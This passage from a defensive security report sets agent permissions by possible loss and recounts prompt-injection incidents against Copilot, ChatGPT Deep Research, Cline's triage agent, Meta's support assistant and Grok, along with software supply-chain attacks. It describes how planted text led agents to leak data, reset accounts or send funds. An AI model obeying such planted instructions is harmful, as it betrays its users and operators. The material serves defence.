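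Running copies of an agent also makes its record look longer than it is. Fifty copies working for a year produce fifty years of activity, but that activity counts as only one test of any weakness they share.

The biggest difference is that an employee's record reflects habits and loyalties that usually change slowly, while an agent's conduct depends on its model and on the text in front of it, which an attacker can change in a moment. A year of correct work on instructions from the company's own staff is no evidence of what the agent will do with a stranger's instructions today. The honesty of the Northern Bank's managers was similarly irrelevant once somebody else was giving the orders. Tests with planted instructions would provide relevant evidence, but an ordinary work history contains few, if any.

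Human attackers often give warnings that software does not, like the behaviour that coworkers noticed. Moore and colleagues also report that 92% of the insiders in a wider set of sabotage cases attacked after a setback at work, such as a dismissal, demotion or dispute. A manager who knows this can watch an employee's access more closely after a demotion, but no comparable event comes before a prompt injection.

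A company gives up less by withholding trust from an agent than from an employee. Andersen and colleagues note that a supportive workplace can weaken an employee's motive to attack, and that close supervision can cause stress. Managers who limit an employee's access may create the grievance they fear. As far as anyone knows, an agent does not turn against a company because its permissions are narrow. The people who use the agent may well resent the limits, however. Bunn and Sagan observe that employees typically ignore security rules they think senseless, which is a good reason to set few limits and to put them where the potential losses are large.

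### Setting permissions by possible loss

*A Risk Management Approach to the "Insider Threat"* treats both trust and inside knowledge as forms of access. On that view, a company should ask what someone could do with its trust before granting it, as it should with a password. For an agent, this means sorting pathways into tiers by the greatest loss that could build up before anyone noticed.

The amount of trust an agent gets should usually depend on the total loss it could cause before someone notices, rather than the loss from one action. Suppose the example company lets its agents pay invoices under $1,000 without review. Each payment looks harmless, but a hijacked agent could make hundreds of them. If the payment software limits the total to $5,000 a day, and somebody reconciles the accounts every five days, the most that can go missing is about $25,000. The limit has to cover all the agents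 together, because copies can fail at the same time. It also has to be enforced by software that the agents cannot change.

The company might settle on three tiers:

| Tier | Greatest loss before anyone notices | Pathways | What a good record can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Up to $1,000 | Lookups of public web pages | Routine review can stop |
| Capped | Up to $50,000 | Payments under $1,000; replies to existing customers; code edits that are easy to undo | The daily limit can rise, but not past the tier's ceiling |
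| Examined | Over $50,000 | Larger payments; code edits that can touch the customer database; permission changes | Nothing: every action still needs examination |

The company's leadership sets the $50,000 line at the most they are willing to lose in one incident that nobody examined in advance. "Don't ask again" rules suit the open tier and, within the daily limit, the capped tier, but not the examined tier.

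Two kinds of pathway, permission changes and combinations of permissions, are easy to rank too low. A permission change does no damage by itself, so the company should rank it by the most damaging action it could make possible. It should rank combinations the same way. If an agent can both read customer records and email strangers, both permissions belong in the examined tier until the company removes one.

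Within these tiers, a good record can still justify fewer checks where random error is the main worry. It cannot move a pathway to a lower tier, because it does not reduce the possible loss.

If the coding agents finish a year without a security incident, a manager might propose to stop reviewing the 100 weekly database edits, which would save $26,000 a year. If a successful attack could cost $1 million and reviews catch 70% of attacks, the reviews pay for themselves when an attack would otherwise succeed more than once every 1,400 weeks, or about 27 years. One clean year can't rule out attacks that frequent. When something has not happened in n independent trials, a standard rule of thumb puts the 95% upper limit on its rate at about 3/n. After 52 clean weeks, that limit is about one attack every 17 weeks. The company would need about 81 clean years to bring it down to one every 1,400 weeks,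 and even then the calculation would assume that attacks come at random and that no attacker was waiting for the reviews to stop.

The examined tier is small. If 60 of the 80 weekly payments are too large for the capped tier, the examined tier holds 180 of the 10,000 weekly actions, and examining them at $5 each costs $900 a week. Examination would cost much more at a company whose agents mostly do dangerous things, and it is often better for such a company to make the actions less dangerous. The example company could let its agents edit a copy of the database software that contains no real customer data, and examine only the step that puts finished changes into use. It could also delay large payments for a day to allow time to cancel them. Either change reduces the possible loss, and a pathway moves down a tier when its possible loss falls below the line.

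Exceptions will come up, often because someone senior asks for them. Bunn and Sagan advise leaders not to overrule security staff for purely personal or political reasons, and a company can make this advice easier to follow by requiring each exception to have a named owner, a stated maximum loss and an expiry date. Raised limits should expire as well. If the supplier replaces the model behind an agent, or an add-on gets a new owner, the old record describes something the company no longer uses, and the daily limits should return to their starting level.

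## Guarding unreviewed actions against planted instructions

The example company leaves lookups of public web pages in its open tier, even though an agent can pick up a planted instruction from a page and act on it later. The company should assume that some of these instructions will get through and set its agents' permissions to limit the damage.

### Why a model can mistake what it reads for instructions

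Ordinary software can keep commands and data apart. If a customer types a command into the name field of a well-built web form, the database stores it as a name instead of running it. A language model has no such separation, so developers mark where the user's request ends and outside material begins, and train models to give users' instructions more weight than those in web pages. This makes models resist most planted instructions, but it doesn't guarantee that they will resist all of them.

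Better training can't remove the problem entirely, because people often want an agent to act on what it reads. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to read a file and follow its instructions. That user has authorised whatever anyone put in the file. Vaguer requests such as "fix this bug" cause a similar problem, because the user hasn't decided which steps are acceptable, and even a more capable model can't infer a decision the user hasn't made.

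Trusted tools can carry outsiders' text too. The security company Tenet planted text in Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software, and had coding agents look up the errors. Tenet reported an 85% success rate across popular agents, which followed the text even when instructed to ignore untrusted data (Muncaster, 2026, *New "Agentjacking" Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*). Tenet sells protection for agents and chose its own tests, so the 85% may not hold elsewhere. Still, the developers had no reason to distrust Sentry, and the weakness was that strangers could write to it. A company's inventory should therefore record who can write to each source, as well as who runs it.

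### From a misled model to a loss

A misled model does little damage if it can only produce text. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) uses the name "lethal trifecta" for the combination that lets an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to text from an attacker, and a way to send data out. Without private data, the agent has nothing worth stealing. If it reads no text from an attacker, the attacker can't redirect it, and if it can't send data out, the attacker never receives any.

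An agent that opens links or displays images from the web can leak data even without access to email, because any request to an outside web server can carry information.

Other attacks don't need a way to send information out, because the action itself does the damage. A payment to the wrong account, for example, is a loss as soon as it clears. A defender should therefore trace each chain from untrusted material to private data or powers and, if the danger is theft of information, to a route out. A reviewer who examines the final action can still stop the attack, but a high-trust pathway has no such reviewer, so the model's mistake takes effect at once.

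### What researchers have demonstrated

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft about a flaw, known as EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an organisation's email and documents to answer employees' questions. Microsoft finished the fix in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on June 11, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

Copilot could use a stranger's email as source material while it had access to the organisation's own content. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how, in the researchers' controlled test, an email caused the assistant to retrieve other data and put it into a request that an attacker could observe and nobody had to approve. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft fixed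 the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports the company's statement that no attacker had exploited it.

ShadowLeak, a similar demonstration, targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when it was connected to a Gmail inbox. Hidden text in an email directed the agent to find sensitive messages and send their contents to an outside address. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the request sending the data came from ChatGPT's servers, so a company monitoring its employees' browsers and computers might have seen nothing. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. There is no evidence that attackers used it against the public.

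### What attackers have done

Cline, which makes a coding agent, suffered an attack in February 2026. Two months earlier, it had set up an agent based on Claude to sort incoming bug reports. Anyone with an account on GitHub, the code-hosting site, could file a report, and the agent could run commands on the machine it ran on. The agent could read the code but not change it. However, it shared storage with the system that published new releases, which an attacker could use to reach the publishing credentials.

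skybrian (2026), in *Postmortem*, reproduces much of Cline's own account. A security researcher, Adnan Khan, reported the weakness on January 1, and Cline did not act until Khan made it public on February 9. Within half an hour it had removed the agent and begun replacing credentials, but it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. On February 17, somebody used that token to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent.

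StepSecurity, an outside monitoring service, detected the release at 11:40 UTC, 14 minutes after it appeared, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*. The release still stayed available for about eight hours, and LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) puts the downloads at roughly 4,000. OpenClaw is a legitimate program and Cline found no sign that user data had leaked, so the intruder did far less damage than the access allowed. Cline has since adopted a publishing system that can use short-lived credentials instead of a stored token, The Hacker News (2026) reports. The link between the bug-report agent and the stolen token is less certain than the other details, because AI Incident Database says only that the intruder "reportedly" got in that way.

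In another real attack, in spring 2026, hackers seized Instagram accounts by typing requests directly to Meta's AI support assistant rather than planting instructions. The assistant helped people who had lost access to their accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video that hackers released on Telegram, in which the assistant linked an account to a new email address and sent that address a password reset code. Hackers defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force.

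The system was supposed to confirm that an email address belonged to the account's owner, but it did not. In Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, the company said that the assistant had worked as intended and that a bug in separate code had skipped the check. Press accounts instead described hackers tricking a chatbot. If Meta is right, the attackers would have got in even if the model had resisted every manipulation. In either case, the remedy is for ordinary software to compare the address provided with the one on file before any reset, whatever the conversation contains.

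Meta discovered the problem on May 31, the day word of it spread on Telegram. The Maine Attorney General (2026) dates the breach to April 17, 44 days earlier, and lists 20,225 people affected. Meta called its Nebraska figure an upper bound because some of the resets may have been genuine, and the same is presumably true of the total. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* cites a 404 Media report that Telegram users had been discussing the flaw since March. Meta turned the assistant off, cancelled the outstanding reset links and made the owners of affected accounts prove their identity. It also promised to repair the check before restoring the assistant. The attackers could not take over accounts that required a second proof of identity at login.

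One agent can also pass an attack to another. In May 2026, an attacker used a coded message on the social network X to manipulate Grok, xAI's chatbot, and Bankrbot, an agent that manages cryptocurrency wallets. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values the stolen tokens at $150,000 to $200,000. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, Bankr's founder said that nobody at xAI administered Grok's wallet and that only Grok's X account controlled it. So anyone who could influence what Grok posted could spend the money. About 80% of the stolen funds were later returned.

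These cases don't show how common such attacks are. Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages, for planted instructions and found that most of the matches were articles about prompt injection. The real ones were mainly experiments or pranks by individual website owners, according to Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. Malicious instructions increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, though Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites, which suggests shared tools. Google's search excluded social media, which it left for a later study, and Common Crawl contains no private email. The scans are therefore decent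 evidence about the open web in early 2026, but weak evidence about attacks aimed at a particular company.

### What a success rate per attempt means

Tests give a better idea of how often a planted instruction works once an agent has read it. Anthropic commissioned one from another company, Trajectory Labs, which tested the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on July 17, 2026. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, withheld them from Anthropic and ran each ten times. In real use, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data.

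| Agent and model | Success rate with automated review | Success rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the percentages correspond to 42 successes in 720 attempts with automated review and 137 without it, so review stopped about 69% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The same calculation isn't possible for Claude. If the 0.09% covers 720 attempts on each of the three models, it represents only two successes in 2,160, too few to show how much review helped. Most of Claude's advantage in this test came from the models rather than the review, since they did better without review than GPT-5.6 Sol did with it.

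Anthropic paid for the evaluation and sells one of the products, and the evaluation's design also limits what the results show. Trajectory Labs prepared the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to the models in the table. The attacks were therefore new to every model tested, but a determined attacker would keep adjusting them. Both products also used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, which lacked the safeguards in Anthropic's and OpenAI's own browser extensions. OpenAI had released a new version of its automated review by the time Anthropic published the results.

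Some risk may remain even if no attack succeeds in testing. If the 720 attempts were independent, the 3/n rule would put the 95% upper limit on the attack success rate at about 0.4%. But they were ten runs of each of 72 scenarios, and runs of the same scenario aren't independent. If all ten always turned out the same way, the evaluation would amount to 72 tests, and the upper limit would be about 4%.

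Both limits apply only to attacks like those in the test. In August 2026, twenty days after Anthropic announced auto mode as the default, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) described an attack found by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who says it works 80% of the time. This is consistent with the evaluation, because Trajectory Labs measured the average success of a fixed set of attacks, while Rehberger looked for one that worked, as a real attacker would.

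Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 5.83% chance of success, an attacker has a 51% chance of succeeding at least once in twelve attempts and a 95% chance in fifty. If each attempt has a 0.09% chance, the attacker needs about 770 attempts for a 50% chance of at least one success.

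If one in every 1,000 pages the example company's agents look up carried a planted instruction of the kind Trajectory Labs tested, the agents would meet six a week. If 5.83% of those succeeded, the company would have even odds of a successful attack within two weeks and should expect about 18 in a year. One page in 1,000 is probably far too high for the open web today, but an attacker who targets the company can email its agents as often as they like, at almost no cost.

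Real attempts are not fully independent. The 42 successes against GPT-5.6 Sol might have come from four or five scenarios that nearly always worked, or from many that worked occasionally. In the first case, repeating a failed attack would not help the attacker, but trying a dozen different ones would still give roughly even odds that one succeeds. Attackers who can see why an attempt failed will do better than the formula predicts. A company should therefore log blocked attempts and treat a cluster of them as a warning, even if none succeeded.

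### Keeping reading apart from acting

Scanning incoming text for attacks and having a second model review each action both lower p, but they depend on recognising the attack. Wang and colleagues point out that the reviewing model may be vulnerable to the same manipulation as the agent. Other defences assume the attack will fool the model, so they limit what happens next.

The simplest defense is to have different agents do the reading and the acting. At the example company, one agent could read suppliers' invoices without access to the payment system and fill in a form with the supplier's name, the invoice number, the amount and the due date. Ordinary software would then check the form and take the supplier's bank details from the company's own records, never from the invoice. A planted instruction could still alter the amount, but it couldn't change who gets the money.

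The form has to be narrow, because a free-text summary from the reading agent might contain the planted instruction, and the acting agent would then trust it as the work of another agent in the system. Numbers, dates and choices from a fixed list leave far less room for such an instruction. But the system can't handle anything the form leaves out, so a person would have to deal with a new supplier, a change of bank details or a note disputing last month's bill.

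CaMeL, a design published in 2025, applies the same idea to tasks that vary with each request. Suppose an employee asks an agent to send the price list to the address in a customer's latest email. One model receives only this request and writes a plan to find the email, extract the address and send the list there. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the address. Ordinary software carries out the plan. If the email also contains an instruction to send the customer database, the software won't send it, because the plan has no such step and the second model can't add one.

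The email could still supply a false address, so CaMeL's software tracks where each piece of data came from and applies rules before using it. The rules might allow a price list to go to any address found in an email, but require a person's approval before sending a contract there.

All this makes the agent less useful, because a plan written in advance can't respond to surprises. An employee couldn't tell the agent to go through an inbox and deal with whatever it finds, for example. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), a survey of 21 proposed permission systems, lists this loss of flexibility as the main weakness of separating models in this way. It also notes that CaMeL and a similar design, FIDES, build their rules into the system, so individual users can't adjust them. PRUDENTIA, a later design based on FIDES, lets users override the rules but asks them on every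 request, which brings back the approval prompts that people stop reading.

Tracking where data came from can be useful even without a planning model. Software labels data and checks the labels before each action. Its rules can stop private data from reaching a public destination and untrusted data from being used to choose, for example, who receives a payment. However, labels spread as the agent works. If it reads one untrusted page and then writes a report, the whole report may count as untrusted, and after a few hours of work there may be little the agent can still do without review.

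Companies can't simply buy most of this. Wang and colleagues found eight research papers on labelling data by trust, but none of the 21 commercial and open-source agent systems they examined in April 2026 offered it to users. They think the main obstacle is that people don't naturally think about where data comes from. None of the 21 proposals in Michael and Roesner's survey fully combined formally defined rules, enforcement that doesn't rely on a model's judgement, and little work for the user. The example company can get some of the benefit with tools it already has by giving its reading agents separate accounts that can't pay, publish or send.

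### The Rule of Two

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published in 2025, turns the chain into a test for each session, meaning one continuous piece of work. Without supervision, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

1. it processes text that an attacker could have written;
2. it has access to private data or sensitive systems;
3. it can change things or communicate with the outside.

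If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check should approve the agent's actions. The third property is broader than the ability to send data out in Willison's trifecta, so the rule also covers attacks that don't steal data. Meta's own support assistant would have broken the rule, because it took requests from anyone, had access to accounts and could start a password reset.

At the example company, the rule might work out like this:

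| Agent's job | Outsiders' text | Private data or sensitive systems | Can change or send | What the company does | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing prices | Yes | No | Yes | Nothing further | Nothing |
| Sorting bug reports | Yes | No | Yes | Allows only labels from a fixed list | The agent can't run code to reproduce a bug |
| Editing database code | No | Yes | Yes | Blocks web pages and bug reports | The agent can't look up documentation online |
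| Answering customers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Has a person approve each reply | $4,500 a week in reviewers' time |

The last row is expensive, and reviewers who approve 900 emails a week will soon stop reading them. The company could instead narrow the three properties by using software that lets the agent open only the record of the customer who wrote in and reply only to the address already on that record. A planted instruction could then do little more than make the agent send customers their own data. If 50 emails a week had to go to other addresses, reviewing them would cost $250. These limits don't meet the rule, since the agent still has all three properties, but they remove the most damaging outcome at about a twentieth of the cost. The agent could still promise a customer a refund that the company doesn't owe, so refunds need their own limit.

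The rule can also permit too much. An agent that reads strangers' text and can post on the company's website has only two of the properties, so the rule allows it, yet an attacker could use it to publish something ruinous. The limits on possible loss therefore still apply to agents that satisfy the rule.

This defense also depends on classifying the agents correctly. Cline's bug-report agent read outsiders' text and could run commands, but its listed permissions didn't include access to publishing credentials, so it might well have passed. The shared storage gave it that access. To find such connections, the company has to trace what each agent's machine, files and accounts can reach, as well as read its list of permissions.

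Memory can connect sessions in the same way. An agent might read a hostile page in one session and save a note, then read that note the next day in a session with access to payments. Each session has only two of the properties, but together they have all three. If the agent can save notes in any session where it reads outsiders' text, the company should treat the stored notes as outsiders' text too.

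## Checking updates from trusted software suppliers

Ordinary software enforces the example company's limits on what its agents can read, pay and send. Most of that software comes from outside suppliers, and an update can quickly replace the code that runs an agent or enforces a limit. Hardly anyone reads an update before installing it, and coding agents can install packages themselves, so installing software is usually a high-trust pathway.

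An attacker can exploit trust in software suppliers by earning that trust as a supplier, taking over a trusted supplier or impersonating one. The attacks on xz, LiteLLM and postmark-mcp each used a different method, and a defence that works against one method can fail against another.

### A patient attacker: xz

xz is a free library for compressing files, and many Linux systems include it. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) follows a contributor using the name Jia Tan, who sent the project a first, harmless patch on October 29, 2021. More patches followed, and they look fine even in hindsight. Lasse Collin maintained xz as an unpaid hobby and had told users that he could not give it much time. In 2022, two strangers emailed the project's mailing list to complain about slow progress and to urge him to hand over to somebody new. Their addresses seem to appear nowhere else online,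 so the attacker probably invented them. By the end of that year Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 Jia Tan published a release.

The harmful version came out on February 24, 2024, almost 28 months after the first patch. It contained a backdoor that let the attacker run commands on some Linux machines without logging in. Part of the backdoor was in test files that reviewers were unlikely to examine, and part was in the release archive but not in the public source code. Testing tools began reporting errors in the backdoored code on March 4. Jia Tan then published a supposed fix. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, was still accepting the new release on March 27. Andres Freund discovered the backdoor and warned the public on March 29, 34 days after the release.

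This is built trust, and it fits Sobel's model of an enemy who tells the truth while the stakes are small. But Jia Tan didn't gain control through good work alone, because invented complaints pushed Collin to hand it over sooner than he might have. A company may depend on a library and still can't see this kind of pressure, but it can tell when the library has only one, tired maintainer or a new one.

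### Captured suppliers: Trivy and LiteLLM

Trivy is a free security scanner from Aqua Security. Software developers run it inside the automated systems that build and publish their products, where it can often read passwords and access keys. Aqua's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) dates the first break-in to late February 2026, when attackers exploited a configuration mistake and stole an access token. The Trivy team disclosed this on March 1 and replaced its credentials, but missed some.

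On March 19, the attackers used the access they still had to publish a harmful version of Trivy. They also altered existing versions of an add-on that runs Trivy in build systems. The harmful code copied any credentials it found and then ran the normal scan, so users saw the results they expected. Aqua contained the attack after about three hours, although it lists the altered add-on as unsafe until the next morning. Three days later, the attackers published more harmful versions because Aqua had still not cut off all their access.

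According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, LiteLLM's build system fetched the Trivy scanner without specifying a version and ran it with access to the token for publishing LiteLLM. On March 24, the attackers used that token to publish two harmful versions of the library.

Callum McMahon of FutureSearch noticed the attack because a mistake in the attackers' code made it keep launching copies of itself until his computer ran out of memory. He had never chosen to install LiteLLM, which was on his computer because a connector for his coding agent needed it. When people reported the problem on LiteLLM's page, the attackers used a maintainer's stolen account to close the report, and 73 other accounts posted 88 comments there within 102 seconds. Companies should therefore get their warnings from a source the supplier doesn't control.

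PyPI, which runs the Python package index, reported in its *Incident Report* (2026) that the packages were live for 2 hours 32 minutes and were downloaded over 119,000 times. Help Net Security reported less than half as many downloads, and LiteLLM (2026) said the packages were live for about 40 minutes. PyPI's figures are probably the best, since it has the index's own records, but downloads overstate the number of victims because automated systems install the same package repeatedly.

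LiteLLM rebuilt its release system within a week, with isolated environments and stricter checks, according to its *Security Update* (2026). On October 21, 2026, the new system published another harmful version. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces this to a master key that LiteLLM had accidentally put in a public code repository in May. The key opened an internal tool for running AI agents. LiteLLM noticed the mistake at the time and removed the file but never cancelled the key, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). In October, an attacker used the key to steal tokens that controlled LiteLLM's code.

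The attacker then used stolen tokens to submit and approve the harmful release, according to *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026). As in the Northern Bank robbery, a rule requiring two approvals gave little protection once one party controlled both. The package stayed on the index for about two hours and had about 49,000 downloads.

Aqua, LiteLLM and Cline all knew that credentials might have leaked, but each left one that still worked. In each case, the later attack did more harm than the original exposure. A company can ask an important supplier how it confirms that an exposed credential no longer works. This reveals more than asking whether the supplier has a policy on replacing credentials.

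### A copied name: postmark-mcp

Postmark is a service that companies use to send email. In September 2025, somebody published a connector called postmark-mcp on npm, the public index of JavaScript packages, so that AI assistants could send email through Postmark. The security company Koi found that a line added in version 1.0.16 sent a blind copy of every email to an address belonging to the publisher.

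According to Koi, the connector worked flawlessly for 15 versions and became part of developers' daily work before it turned harmful. Koi warned that a tool can be "completely legitimate for months" before this happens. Postmark repeated part of this account, writing that the attacker "built trust over 15 versions". By this account, the case resembles the xz attack on a smaller scale.

The dates don't support that reading. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) dates the first version to September 15 and the last to September 17, and The Hacker News gives the same dates for the upload and the harmful version. The 15 clean versions were therefore released within about two days. The download counts also suggest a short history. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week and The Hacker News reported 1,643 in total, which is about eight days of downloads at that rate.

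Users mostly relied on Postmark's name. The attacker had copied Postmark's genuine code and published it under the same name on npm, where Postmark had no such package at the time. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*, the copy credited a Postmark employee who had created a separate, genuine project with that name. The publisher also had 31 other packages on npm, which may have lent the account some credibility. But two days of updates is too short to be a useful record, and the attacker did not take over anything of Postmark's. The best protection against this kind of imitation is to reach the package through a link on the supplier's own website before first installing it.

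postmark-mcp would also have defeated a careful reviewer. The connector added the hidden recipient after the agent had handed over the message, so an approval prompt would have shown an ordinary email to an ordinary customer. At the example company, a person could have read all 900 emails a week and caught none of the copies. The evidence was in the email service's delivery logs, which is where Snyk and Postmark told users to look.

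### How often attackers wait

xz is the only one of these attacks that clearly depended on built trust. If Trivy and LiteLLM's March release count as one campaign, and Cline and LiteLLM's October release as two more, there were three takeovers, one imitation and one patient impostor. That isn't a sample from which to estimate a rate, because these cases are well known precisely for being unusual or large.

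Broader evidence also suggests that few attackers take the time to earn trust first. PyPI reports that most malicious software on its index arrives in new packages, many with names chosen to resemble popular ones, so the typical attacker there has no record. In *Plugin4Shell*, the security company AIR mentions 925 agent skills (small add-ons) that were already in use when someone took over their repositories, and it counts 134,000 affected agents. AIR sells protection for add-ons, and its summary doesn't make clear how many of these takeovers were attacks and how many were its own demonstration.

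Earning trust before attacking takes a long time, which may explain why few attackers do it. Someone who can steal a token has little reason to spend two years writing patches. Jia Tan worked for 28 months before releasing a backdoor, and it was discovered within five weeks. By contrast, the group that poisoned Trivy on March 19 was publishing its own versions of LiteLLM by March 24, exploiting a reputation that other people had built over years.

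However, incident reports miss some patient attackers. An impostor who hasn't attacked yet looks just like a helpful contributor, and one whose backdoor nobody finds isn't counted. Takeovers are easier to notice, so the reports probably overstate their share of attacks.

A company should therefore expect takeovers most often and choose its routine defences accordingly. Against the rarer impostor, it has to rely more on limiting what the software can access.

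### Testing a seven-day wait

A waiting period is a setting that stops a computer from installing any software version published within, say, the last seven days. It gives other people time to find and remove a harmful release first. PyPI recommends a waiting period, using three days as its example, and advises developers to set it for the whole machine so they don't have to remember it.

The results of a seven-day wait would have varied widely:

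| Harmful release | Time until removal or public warning | What a seven-day wait would have done |
|---|---|---|
| Trivy, March 2026 (new version) | About 3 hours | Avoided it |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes | Avoided it |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | About 2 hours | Avoided it |
| postmark-mcp, September 2025 | About 8 days | Installed it about a day before the warning |
| xz, February 2024 | 34 days | Installed it about 27 days before the warning |

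In these five cases, waiting seven days would have worked no better than waiting one, because the three takeovers were discovered within hours and the other two attacks went undetected for more than a week. A ten-day wait would have avoided postmark-mcp, and a wait of about five weeks would have avoided xz. Even a wait that is too short to avoid an attack can reduce the damage. A company that installed postmark-mcp after seven days would have leaked about one day of email instead of eight.

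Waiting to install an update can also protect people further down the supply chain. If LiteLLM's build system had refused versions of Trivy less than a week old, the harmful version would probably have been removed before LiteLLM could install it, and the attackers would have needed another way to get LiteLLM's publishing token.

Waiting to install an update helps partly because other people don't wait. PyPI received 13 reports from users about LiteLLM in March, and McMahon found the problem because his machine installed the new version within about an hour. If everyone had waited a week, those users would have encountered the same code a week later. Companies that scan new releases automatically would still have checked it on the first day. Koi says its scanner flagged postmark-mcp as soon as the harmful version appeared, but the public warning came about eight days later. If everyone waited,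 early detection would therefore be less likely but still possible.

Linux distributions have long used a version of this delay. The xz backdoor reached Debian's "unstable" and "testing" editions and the development and beta editions of Fedora, another Linux distribution. When Debian rebuilt its own machines as a precaution, it used its stable edition. A company that ran only stable editions was in effect waiting much longer than five weeks, without having to set a delay for each library.

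For the example company, three to ten days is a reasonable default. A month or more makes sense for software that rarely needs new features and could cause a loss in the examined tier. The connector that sends payments is a good candidate for this longer period.

### The cost of late security fixes

Many updates fix security flaws, and publishing a fix can draw attackers' attention to the flaw. A company that delays every update by a week stays exposed to known flaws for a week longer.

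Suppose that 20 security fixes a year matter to the example company. Delaying each by seven days adds a total of 140 days of exposure across the flaws they fix. If the daily chance that someone exploits a given flaw against the company is one in 5,000, the delay adds about 2.8 percentage points to its yearly risk. Suppose also that the company has a 2% chance each year of installing a poisoned update, and that the delay would prevent four out of five such installations. The delay then removes 1.6 points of risk and adds 2.8, so the company is worse off if the two kinds of attack do similar damage.

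With a daily chance of one in 50,000, the delay adds only 0.28 points and the wait is clearly worthwhile. In general, if s is the number of security fixes a year, w the wait in days, h the daily chance of an attack through one unfixed flaw, r the yearly chance of a poisoned update and c the share of poisoned updates that the wait avoids, waiting reduces the number of attacks when

r × c > s × w × h.

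Few companies know h or r well enough to use this formula, and h varies enormously. It is much higher for a flaw in a public website than for one in a tool that runs on a single machine with no outside connections.

The company can avoid most of the problem by letting security fixes skip the wait. PyPI advises combining waiting periods with a scan for known flaws. It notes that Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that propose updates automatically, already exempt security updates by default. This brings s close to zero, while most ordinary updates still wait.

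But an attacker who controls a supplier's account can use the exemption to avoid the wait by describing any release as an urgent security fix. The company should therefore require a notice from a source other than the supplier's release page, such as a public database of flaws, before it skips the wait. Twenty fixes a year is few enough for a person to read each notice and decide whether the flaw affects a system that outsiders can reach. If it doesn't, the fix can wait like any other update.

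### Knowing which version arrives, and from where

A wait sets how old a new version must be before it can be installed. Pinning, or fixing exact versions, prevents a new version from being installed unless somebody asks for it. The usual method is a lock file, which lists every package an application uses and a cryptographic fingerprint of each. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file's contents, so any change to the file produces a different one. The installer rejects any file whose fingerprint doesn't match the one listed. The list has to include packages that other packages depend on, or it would miss cases like McMahon's.

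PyPI estimates that between 40% and 50% of LiteLLM installations took the newest version rather than a version chosen in advance. At its usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, LiteLLM would have had about 258,000 during the 152 minutes of exposure, and the harmful versions had 119,000 downloads, or 46% of that. According to Snyk, Aider, a coding agent set to use a specific version of LiteLLM, was safe. METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, a university's notice to its users, repeats LiteLLM's statement that customers using its official ready-made image were unaffected because the image also uses specific versions.

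A lock file needs a waiting period as well. A developer who refreshed the file on the morning of March 24 would have recorded the harmful version's fingerprint, and the installer would have accepted that version from then on. The fingerprint only shows that the company received the file the index offered, even if that file was harmful. Snyk points out that LiteLLM's harmful files passed the standard integrity checks because the attackers had published them with a genuine token.

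When a supplier's build system creates a package, it can sign a record of origin stating which source code it used and which process built it. PyPI notes that such records let users notice when a release has bypassed the supplier's usual process. This helps against a thief who has only a publishing token, as in March, if the supplier normally issues records and the user's installer checks for them. LiteLLM did not adopt the system that issues these records until after that attack.

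The record of the harmful version's origin would not have helped in October, because it would have accurately shown that the version came from LiteLLM's own system, which had "built, signed and published" it, in LiteLLM's words. LiteLLM has since stopped signing with a stored key, which leaves less for an intruder to steal but doesn't stop one who controls the build system. A record would have given partial protection against the xz attack. It could have exposed the difference between the release archive and the public source code, but Jia Tan was a legitimate maintainer and could have looked for a way to put all the malicious code in the source.

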